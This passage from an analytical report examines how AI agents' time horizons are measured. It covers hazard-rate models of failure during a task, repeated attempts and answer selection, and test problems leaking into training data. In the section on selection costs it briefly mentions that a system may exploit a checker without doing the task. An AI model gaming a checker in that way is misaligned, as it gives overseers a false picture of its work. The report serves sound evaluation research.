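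Even so, a ratio above three can arise because tasks differ in kind, with the failure rate staying constant during each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half the tasks of every length and 30 minutes on the other half. Each half follows Ord's formula exactly, but across all the tasks the 50% horizon is about 97 minutes and the 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of nearly five. Failures on the harder half lower the success rate on short tasks, while successes on the easier half keep it up on long ones. Ord described this effect in a footnote to his original paper.

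### Replies that fit a falling failure rate

Hamilton (2026) tested a more flexible model on METR's data. He used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive:

P = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s sets the level of risk, and the shape k determines how the risk changes during a task. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as Ord had assumed. If k is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If k is below 1, the rate falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task will probably finish it.

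Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had much lower overall risk but no consistent change in k. At k = 0.6, the formula implies that the 50% horizon is about 6.6 times the 80% horizon. These results persuaded Ord to drop the constant rate. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) concludes that agents' failure rates probably decline during a task. He remained puzzled that Opus 4.5 had much the same k as other agents despite the unusually wide gap between its 50% and 80% horizons.

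The data aren't sufficient to determine which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve for seven others. The two curves are nearly the same at moderate success rates but differ at high ones. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve.

A more basic objection is that k may not measure how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths, so a curve fitted to them mixes changes within a task with differences between tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if a logistic curve's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, the curve could come entirely from tasks with constant failure rates that differ from one task to another. It could also come from tasks whose failure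 rates rise as they go on. When Zhao simulated a mixture of tasks with constant rates and fitted a Weibull curve, the estimate of k was 0.53. Hamilton's values of k are therefore compatible with agents whose risk of failure never falls during a task.

### When every run has to succeed

Repeated runs of the same task provide information that the curve lacks. The measure pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed (k here is the number of runs, not the Weibull shape). It is stricter than coverage, which needs only one success. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, pass^k is p to the power k. A benchmark's pass^k is the average of these values over its tasks, so two agents with the same single-attempt score can have very different pass^k values. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a pass^4 of about 6%, while one that always passes half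 the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^4 of 50%.

Repeated runs by METR's agents on the same task agree more often than they would if each run were independent. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted under independence. Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who fitted pass^4 curves to METR's runs to estimate the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. On average across models, the ordinary horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as this all-four horizon. At that ratio, a model with a four-hour horizon would have an all-four horizon of about an hour and 40 minutes.

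If the failure rate were constant, the all-four horizon would be shorter than the single-attempt horizon by a factor of four, because passing a task four times would be as hard as passing a task of the same kind that was four times as long. This holds however much the tasks differ, as long as the mix is the same at every length. If the failure rate fell during a task, the factor would be larger than four, because the later parts of a long task would be safer than a fresh start. The observed factor is less than four, which points in the opposite direction from Hamilton's reading.

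Zhao applied the same reasoning to pairs of runs in METR's two public data releases. In the main analyses, no model's confidence interval indicated a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the older release, runs launched at separate times indicated a rising rate. In the newer release, three of the five strong models with suitable data gave the same result, but the effect was no longer clear for any of the ten strongest models when Zhao kept only the tasks on which people had been timed. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, although Zhao reports checking it.

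Zhao gives two explanations for the apparent rise. Errors may compound, making the later parts of a task riskier than the earlier ones. Or human time may predict difficulty only loosely, so some tasks are well within an agent's ability and others are beyond it, whatever their length. METR's finding that GPT-5 always passed a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third fits the second explanation more easily. If random errors over a series of steps were the main cause of failure, outcomes would vary more from run to run. Researchers would have to cut the same task to several lengths and run each version repeatedly to separate the two explanations.

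### Execution tested without planning

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, avoided the problem of mixed tasks by building a task whose length they could set. They gave a language model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model was given one or more words and had to add their values to a running total. The words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to execute the steps.

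The first test used two families of openly available models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered without intermediate reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first addition, but with one word per turn, even the best model had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

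The models also became less accurate at each turn as the task went on, which a constant error rate doesn't predict. Two possible causes were the growing amount of text and the model's own mistakes in that text. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so text length alone was not much of a problem for them. As the share of errors rose, their accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, including its errors. Larger models were no less prone to it.

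Reasoning models largely did not show this effect. With reasoning switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct results may weaken the habit of continuing a pattern, and that the models may treat each turn more independently because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the text. Removing old turns also helped models without reasoning, but this only works if later steps don't need the removed material. Telling models to recheck their previous answers had mixed results, because the checks used up space and introduced new errors.

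Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With it, and at a required accuracy of 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and GPT-5 completed 2,176. If errors were independent and never corrected, GPT-5's result would mean roughly one error in 10,000 steps. A model can therefore carry out a very long chain of steps in its reasoning before it answers, at least when each step is simple and the plan is given.

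It is less clear whether this applies to real agents. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require searching and other tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one shopping case, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try. The adding task also has no irreversible actions or misleading screens, so success on it is only a minimum requirement for long agentic work.

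### Length without extra steps

Answering a question about a longer video is a longer task, but it doesn't require a longer chain of dependent actions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on the shortest videos and still answered about two thirds correctly on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If it had faced a constant risk of failure per minute of footage, with an 81.7% chance of success on a one-minute video, its chance on a 45-minute video would have been about one in 9,000, apart from lucky guesses. METR reports similar results on other video benchmarks. On LongVideoBench, GPT-4o's score dropped by only 10% between the shortest and longest groups, and models usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

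METR suspects that the number of basic steps stays about the same as videos get longer. Questions about an hour of video and a short clip may both require the viewer to connect two or three moments. For tasks where human time does predict difficulty well, METR suggests that the chance of success may be the product of the chances of success at many steps, and that longer tasks have more steps. The video results support the idea that dependent steps matter more than duration, but they don't show that steps cause the decline in success on other tasks, such as LiveCodeBench problems, where length may not be the main source of difficulty.

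### How much of the gap accumulated error can explain

Compounding explains why success falls as tasks get longer, but not why horizons differ between kinds of work. A contest solution is also a chain of steps, and one wrong step usually ruins the answer. Some of these chains are long, such as the proofs an experimental OpenAI model wrote for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In Ord's model, the horizon is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so an explanation for a horizon 40 times shorter must account for 40 times as many fatal errors per minute of human work.

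A solver can easily fix mistakes in its private working before it gives an answer. If it catches and repairs half of the errors that would otherwise be fatal, its failure rate halves and its horizon doubles. For recovery alone to produce a 40-fold gap, the solver would have to repair 97.5% of the errors that ruin the agent's work. Software agents act on real files and carry their mistakes forward, yet their horizons in mid-2025 were in the same range as those for contests, which is evidence against so large an effect. But software agents can often undo a change or rerun a test, so they are a weaker test of irreversible actions than agents that send emails or place orders would be.

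The slopes also don't fit the idea that dependent actions are the agents' main handicap. If they were, success should fall faster with task length in agentic work than in contests. METR's figures imply a slope β of about 1.4 for LiveCodeBench and 0.6 for software tasks, while Ord's model corresponds to about 0.85 between the 80% and 50% points. The LiveCodeBench slope depends on rough guesses of human time, so it can't rule out a moderate effect, but these figures don't suggest an unusually steep decline for agents.

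Accumulated error probably contributes more to the gap between text and screen tasks, where it magnifies an existing weakness. Suppose an OSWorld task takes 15 actions and any wrong action ruins it. The 40% success rate of the best systems in mid-2025 would then correspond to 94% reliability per action, and the human rate of about 72% to 98%. A difference of four percentage points per action thus becomes more than 30 points per task. At 99.9% reliability per action, the same task would succeed more than 98% of the time. The systems' 6% error rate per action needs a separate explanation. METR notes that OSWorld's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which are errors of perception or control that would occur even in a single-step task.

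## Repeated attempts, majority voting and answer selection

A single wrong step can ruin a solution, but a system can write many solutions to the same problem and submit only one. Some well-known contest scores were produced this way, while METR's software horizons come from single runs, so extra attempts could explain part of an apparent lead on contests. How much they help depends on how the system picks its answer and whether its attempts fail on the same problems.

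### Four ways to use many attempts

In majority voting, the system answers the same question many times and submits the most frequent final answer. This requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters. The method succeeds when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong answer, even if it doesn't get more than half of the votes.

If a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers, at 10% each, a vote among 64 attempts will almost always pick the right answer. But if 40% of attempts are right and 45% share the same mistake, the vote is right only about a third of the time with 64 attempts, and adding more attempts lowers that further, to about 4% with 1,000.

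Majority voting often makes small models less likely to answer hard science questions correctly. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small models that had no special training in reasoning. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and on 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because voting greatly raised the chance of a right answer on some questions.

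Reasoning models are right more often, but their errors are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. On 500 MATH problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched was 38% without reasoning and 51% with it, and wrong answers also matched more often with reasoning in all nine other comparisons. Voting over eight attempts still closed about a quarter of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and a perfect score on MATH in both modes, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which the vote could go wrong.

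Polling different models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on a set of legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

A learned scorer is a separate model trained to estimate how good an answer is. The system writes many answers, the scorer rates each one, and the system submits the one rated highest. This doesn't require checking whether answers match, so it could in principle work for essays. It fails when the scorer rates a convincing mistake too highly, and a larger pool of answers is more likely to contain one. Submitting the scorer's choice instead of the majority's can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote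 Help?* (2026) therefore counts corrected and spoiled answers separately, since overall accuracy gives only the difference between them. Using a model's own confidence instead of a scorer takes little extra compute, but it seems to add little. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat a plain vote.

Filtering by tests means running every candidate solution on a set of tests, discarding those that fail, and submitting one of the rest. The tests have to catch most errors. If 10% of a model's programs are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests, a system that keeps trying until a program passes will be right two thirds of the time (10 / 15), however many attempts it makes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this ceiling can prevent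 a weak model from ever matching one attempt by a much stronger model. When they assigned a penalty to wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

Coverage, or pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, researchers make N attempts at a task, count the C correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes a correct one:

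pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

If two of ten attempts at a task are correct, the single-attempt score, pass@1, is 20%, and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The benchmark's coverage is the average pass@5 over its tasks.

A real system can achieve this score only with a perfect checker to identify the correct attempt. Software that checks formal proofs comes close, but on an exam only the answer key can do this. Guessing also raises coverage. Eight random guesses would cover 90% of four-option questions, and 1,000 random guesses would cover 63% of AIME questions.

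### How much longer the horizon gets

METR's curve can be used to estimate how much repeated attempts lengthen a horizon. If all tasks of a given length are equally hard for the model, attempts are independent, and a perfect checker picks out any success, the model solves a task within eight attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8, where p is its chance on one attempt. This probability reaches 50% when p is 8.3%. The log-odds of 8.3% are −2.4, so with β at 0.6 the new horizon is 2.4 / 0.6 = 4 doublings above the single-attempt horizon, or 16 times as long.

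| Attempts | Horizon at β = 0.6 | Horizon at β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 | 2.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 8 | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| 64 | 185 hours | 14 hours |

Real gains are smaller because the attempts come from the same model. A model that lacks a needed fact or misreads an ambiguous question will probably make the same mistake every time. On about a third of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, all six of METR's runs failed, so its coverage of those tasks was about 67%. Six independent attempts with a 50% chance each would give 98%. If coverage falls with task length at the same slope of 0.6, six attempts would roughly double the horizon, whereas independent attempts would increase it elevenfold.

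AIME results show the same pattern. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) lists average scores and coverage over eight attempts for several small models. In one set of runs on AIME 2026, OLMo-3-7B-Think averaged 71.2% and reached 90.0% coverage, failing three of the 30 questions on every attempt. If every question had been equally hard and the attempts independent, coverage would have been above 99.9%. Across the three sets of runs, the rise from average score to coverage would lengthen a horizon computed at β = 0.6 by a factor of 3 to 4.5.

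### From AlphaCode to o1

DeepMind's AlphaCode was an early demonstration of mass sampling in programming contests. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) used it to generate up to a million programs for each problem, half in Python and half in C++. Running these on the example tests in the problem statement eliminated about 99% of them. A second model then generated more test inputs, and the system grouped the remaining programs by their outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. The grouping works like a vote because programs that behave alike count as the same answer, even if their code differs.

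With ten submissions per problem, sampling a million programs instead of 1,000 increased the share of problems solved on the development set from 21.0% to 34.2%. On about a tenth of the problems, no program passed even the example tests.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 MATH problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best result from voting or a learned scorer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, because neither method could find the correct answers when they were rare.

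Lucky guesses probably don't explain most of this coverage. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, an easier set, and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. They also found that the answer key was wrong for one GSM8K problem that the larger Llama model never "solved" in 10,000 attempts.

Brown and colleagues also tested whole agent runs on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues that a system has to fix by editing code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the issues with one run each. With 250 runs per issue, at least one run succeeded on 56% of them. The best published single-attempt result at the time was 43%. Repeated attempts can therefore help with agentic work as well as exam questions. However, the 56% figure relies on the benchmark's own tests to identify a successful run, and a programmer with a new bug would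 have to write equally good tests first.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) reports that the reasoning model o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scorer ranked 1,000 attempts. If every question takes 12 minutes and β is 0.6, these scores give horizons of about 40 minutes, 75 minutes and four hours. If β is 1.2, the horizons are about 22, 30 and 53 minutes.

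The choice of procedure thus changes one model's horizon on one exam by a factor of 2.4 to 6. The mid-2025 horizons for contests and software lay within a fourfold range, so this is enough to make contests look well ahead, but it is much less than the 40- to 100-fold gap between these domains and computer use. The main AIME figures in METR's cross-domain comparison should be less affected than those in company announcements, because they came from tests that Epoch AI ran in a standard way.

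Voting raised o1's score on GPQA Diamond only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and it lowered the score on the biology questions from 69.2% to 68.4%. Multiple-choice answers are as easy to compare as AIME answers, so the small gain is more likely due to repeated attempts making the same errors.

Programming contests limit the number of submissions, so a system that generates many candidate programs must choose which to submit. OpenAI tested a version of o1 with further training in programming on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with the same limit of 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants. It scored 213 points when the system chose its submissions using tests and a learned scorer. Choosing at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. This last score is essentially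 a measure of coverage, because the contest's grader identifies the successful program.

### Averages, votes and random seeds

A score labelled "@64" can be the average over 64 attempts, the result of a vote that selects the most common answer, or coverage, which counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct. If 20 of a model's 64 answers to a question are correct and 25 give the same wrong answer, the average is 31%, the vote scores zero and coverage is 100%. Averaging over more attempts makes the estimate of the single-attempt score less noisy without raising its expected value, whereas more attempts can raise coverage but never lower it.

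Averaging matters because scores on short exams vary widely from run to run. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the model's random choices. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points and varied most on the two smallest exams. One question is worth 3.3 percentage points on a 30-question AIME set. Under the same assumptions as for o1, runs scoring 70% and 80% would give horizons of 32 and 60 minutes.

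Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on such exams. DeepSeek averaged 64 for its small R1 models and DeepScaleR's developers averaged 16, but some other developers reported a single run. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also warns against comparing models by one pass over the 30 questions of AIME 2025, and adds that even two sets of five runs can differ.

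Newer and harder tests have the same problem. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 research-level mathematics problems, once through OpenAI's web application and once with its own software. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six problems (13%) in each run and eight (17%) across both, so it solved four problems twice. If the successes had fallen on random problems, the runs would usually have shared one or none and solved about eleven different problems in total.

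Companies disclose much less about attempts at open problems than they do about exams. Adamczewski and Bloom, who built the benchmark described below, quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained in a 2026 lecture that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Tao also objected that companies often leave out the number of attempts and the computing cost. OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August 2026. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi called the results fantastic for $2,000 but pointed out that a full account would include the cost of any failed attempts.

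### Erdős problems under a fixed budget

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Epoch AI's benchmark of open problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, shows what repeated attempts add when the checker is nearly perfect. It consists of 68 conjectures that nobody had resolved by August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

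Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved any conjectures under these rules. It resolved two, for a score of 3%. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with the same model, often with larger budgets and different agent settings. Across all attempts, the model resolved five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
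| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Of these 192 attempts, 14 succeeded, or about 7%. With a 7% chance on every attempt, the model would have resolved about 13 conjectures at least once. It resolved five because the successes were concentrated on a few conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that the six disproofs of conjecture 74 used three distinct arguments.

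Every success on the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, so the larger budgets may have mattered more than the number of attempts. At $300 or less, the model resolved two conjectures every time and never resolved the others. However, an agent that knows it has only $300 may work differently from one with more to spend.

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per resolved conjecture, compared with roughly $20,000 in total and $10,000 per resolved conjecture for the benchmark run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) repeatedly warns against treating the five resolved conjectures as a benchmark score, since budgets, settings and numbers of attempts varied.

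Even a fixed budget can be hard to enforce. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices when the tests ran, so Adamczewski and Bloom used another model's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that reached the supposed $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Once the true prices were known, Adamczewski and Bloom stopped counting the $405 disproof of conjecture 1 as a success, which lowered the score from three to two.

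By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The page lists benchmark runs, Epoch AI's other attempts and outside solutions separately. The count of 17 isn't based on a fixed budget, and the number of failed attempts is unknown, so it can't be converted into a success rate for any model.

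### What selection costs in different kinds of work

Selecting an answer is easy when it is a number, because a program can compare 64 AIME answers almost instantly. Nearly all the computation goes into generating them. Proofs are harder to compare because a written argument has to be translated into Lean before software can check it. Epoch AI cites an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean code to formalise, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a result the proof relied on.

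When tests are used to choose among code solutions, the choice is only as reliable as the tests. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that could give different verdicts on the same solution, so a system that makes many attempts has more chances to pass by luck. In CodeContests, the collection of contest problems created for AlphaCode, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one program that the collection listed as correct. A system may also exploit a checker without doing the task.

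Open-ended work usually has neither matching answers nor adequate tests. Eight drafts of a market analysis will all differ, and someone has to read them to choose the best. If reading each draft carefully takes an hour, choosing one takes a full working day, possibly longer than writing the analysis would have taken. Some tasks can't be repeated at all. Although an agent can make eight attempts on copies of a virtual machine, it can't send a customer eight versions of an email and keep the best one.

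These differences would favour contests over agentic work if each used the best available selection method. METR fits its software horizons to every run rather than selecting between runs, so a task with one success in six gets little credit, whereas coverage would count it as solved. A contest horizon based on voting or ranking therefore isn't comparable with METR's software horizon, even if both use the same formula and accurate human times.

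Selecting from several attempts can be a legitimate way to produce a working program, since the customer has no reason to care how many drafts were discarded if the price includes them. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues found that the cheaper DeepSeek model, given five runs per issue, solved 29.6% of the issues at least once, for about $11 in total. With one run per issue, GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The comparison somewhat favours DeepSeek, because its successful runs were identified with the benchmark's own tests at no charge, but it shows that a weaker model with several attempts can get a result for less money.

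A fair comparison between contests and agentic tasks would fix the total budget per task, including failed attempts and checking. Fixing the number of attempts is not enough, because an agent can test and repair its work many times within one run, and a reasoning model can try several approaches before it answers. The system should choose its answer using only information that a real user would have, which excludes answer keys and hidden tests. The submission limit should also be the same, and researchers should set the selection rule before they see the results. Reporting the single-attempt average alongside the selected result would separate the model's ability from the contribution of selection.

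If the human time for a contest problem includes time spent by contestants who failed to solve it, as METR's AIME times do, the cost of the model's solution should also include generating its discarded answers.

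## Test problems seen in training

Even a single-attempt score overstates a model's ability if the model's training data included the test problems. Contests publish their problems, and language models train on much of the public web. A model that has memorised the answer to an AIME question can give the right number without doing any mathematics. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test problems or their solutions in training data.

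Solutions reach the web even when the organisers don't post them. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) releases no standard solutions, but Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, built marking schemes from solutions on a public mathematics forum. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point to GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems with their official solutions. There are also ready-made collections, such as NuminaMath, which pairs 860,000 competition problems with solutions. Developers commonly delete training text that shares long word sequences with a test, but this filter can miss reworded copies.

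Contamination can also be indirect. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) includes cases where a developer uses a test to choose between versions of a model, which favours versions that happen to suit that test. A new contest may also contain old material. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems online, although most of these problems were easy.

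### Old exams against new ones

A model can't have memorised a problem written after its training data ended. Balunovic and colleagues therefore compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two contests, AIME and the harder but less famous Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). One year's exam may be easier than the next, so they used human results to correct for differences in difficulty. If the same rank among contestants required 10 correct answers one year and 9 the next, a model's score should fall by a similar amount.

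Many models did better on AIME 2024 than this correction predicted, often by 10 to 20 percentage points, and QwQ-Preview-32B did better by about 40. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, probably because fewer copies of its problems end up in training data. This difference is good evidence of contamination, since a general weakness on new problems should have appeared in both contests.

The same pattern appears more weakly in written proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.4% better on olympiad problems from before its data cut-off than on later ones, and two other models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. But only a fifth of the problems came after Gemini's cut-off, and for some contests the difference was mixed or reversed. Differences in difficulty could also explain part of the gap.

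### Altered problems

If a model relies on memory, changing the numbers in a problem should make its stored answer wrong. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 522 problems from the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates in North America, and programs that generate new versions of 100 of them. For 63 of these, the programs change the variable names and wording but keep the answer. For the other 37, they also change the numbers. In one problem, the solver has to count the grid points with coordinates from 0 to 2011 that can't be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 10,053. When the programs replace 2011 with 4680, the same argument gives 23,398.

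OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, scored 41.9% on the full set of original problems. It did worse on the altered problems, but the size of the drop is unclear because Gulati and colleagues give it as 19.6 percentage points in their abstract and 17% in their results. The other 18 models also tended to do worse on the altered problems, and for ten of them the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

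This method can underestimate contamination. To imitate a leak, Gulati and colleagues trained a model until it had memorised many of the original problems. Its score on those rose from 23% to 80%, but its score on the altered versions also rose, from 12% to 33%. When only the variable names change, a model can still reuse the memorised answer, and even when the numbers change, it may still reuse the method.

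Writing new problems from scratch avoids this difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 problems for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, matching the GSM8K set of grade-school word problems in number of steps and size of answers. In 15-minute trials, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was no harder. The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new set than on GSM8K. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems also tended to have larger drops in score, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test.

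The leading models did about equally well on both sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models may have seen GSM8K but were good enough at arithmetic not to depend on it. Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score didn't drop, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Contamination therefore doesn't always inflate a score by much, especially when the model could solve the problems anyway.

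Frontier models can still fail on altered versions of harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of performance dropping after changes such as new wording, typos and irrelevant information. These are selected examples, and ignoring irrelevant information is an extra skill, so the drops are better evidence that models are sensitive to such changes than that they rely on memory.

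### Truncated problems

The most direct test of whether a model saw a problem in training is to show it the start of the problem and ask it to continue. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the opening words of a question about positive integers greater than 1. The model completed the question word for word, including the number 2^24, which nothing in the opening suggested, and then gave the correct answer. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, continued with a different question.

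Wu and colleagues repeated this with whole benchmarks and with a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. They showed each model the first 60% of every problem and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (the contests that lead to AIME) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
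| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. A few exact completions are weak evidence that a model saw the problems in training, because some endings are easy to guess. When Wu and colleagues showed 80% of each problem, Llama completed 10% of AIME 2025 correctly, even though it was released before the exam. But guessing can't explain why Qwen completed over half of an old benchmark and none of the new one.

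Memorised problems can also make a training method look better than it is. Other researchers had found that Qwen's MATH-500 score improved even when they rewarded its answers at random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this, then trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. They concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve answers it had already memorised. Their main tests covered small open models, so the percentages can't be applied to the commercial models with the longest horizons.

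### How much leaks lengthen a horizon

Under METR's formula, a leak that raises a score from 80% to 90% makes the horizon about 2.5 times as long if β is 0.6, and 1.6 times as long if β is 1.2. A 20-point rise from 70% to 90%, which matches the upper end of the usual inflation on AIME 2024, multiplies the horizon by 4.8 at the lower β and 2.2 at the higher. Leaks of this size could change which domain within the fourfold band of mid-2025 appeared to be ahead.

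Leaked test problems couldn't produce the time-horizon gap to computer use. At β = 0.6, a 40-fold difference would require leaks to raise a score from a true 27% to 90%. Even raising it from 50% to 90% would lengthen the time horizon only about 13-fold.

METR's comparison is also probably less affected by training on test problems than the AIME 2024 results are, because its Mock AIME problems are likely to have fewer copies online than the real exam's problems. The MATH problems, however, had been public for years.

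### Leaks in software tests

Contamination widens the gap between contests and software only if it is worse for contests, and software benchmarks leak too. The issues in SWE-bench come from public code repositories, where the original fixes are usually public too. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked to make sure the problems were solvable. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Of 138 problems it examined that models often failed, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Because leaks raise scores while these faulty tests lower them, the audit doesn't show whether the overall scores were too high or too low.

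Memorisation is hard to measure, and a ranking of benchmarks by contamination can depend on which sign of it researchers choose. *Towards the Generalizability of Leveraging ChatGPT in APR via Self-enhancing* (2026) compares three collections of program bugs. ChatGPT reproduced existing code most often on Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects. But when measured by how predictable the code was to the model, memorisation appeared strongest on HumanEval-Java, which derives from one of the most widely used programming tests.

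SWE-bench is not part of METR's software suite. Tasks that researchers write for an evaluation probably have fewer copies online than national exam problems, and a short answer is easier to memorise than a working program. Contamination is therefore likely to inflate results on contests more than on METR's software tasks. But METR found about the same time horizons for the two in mid-2025, so correcting for contamination would tend to make the contest horizon shorter than the software one.

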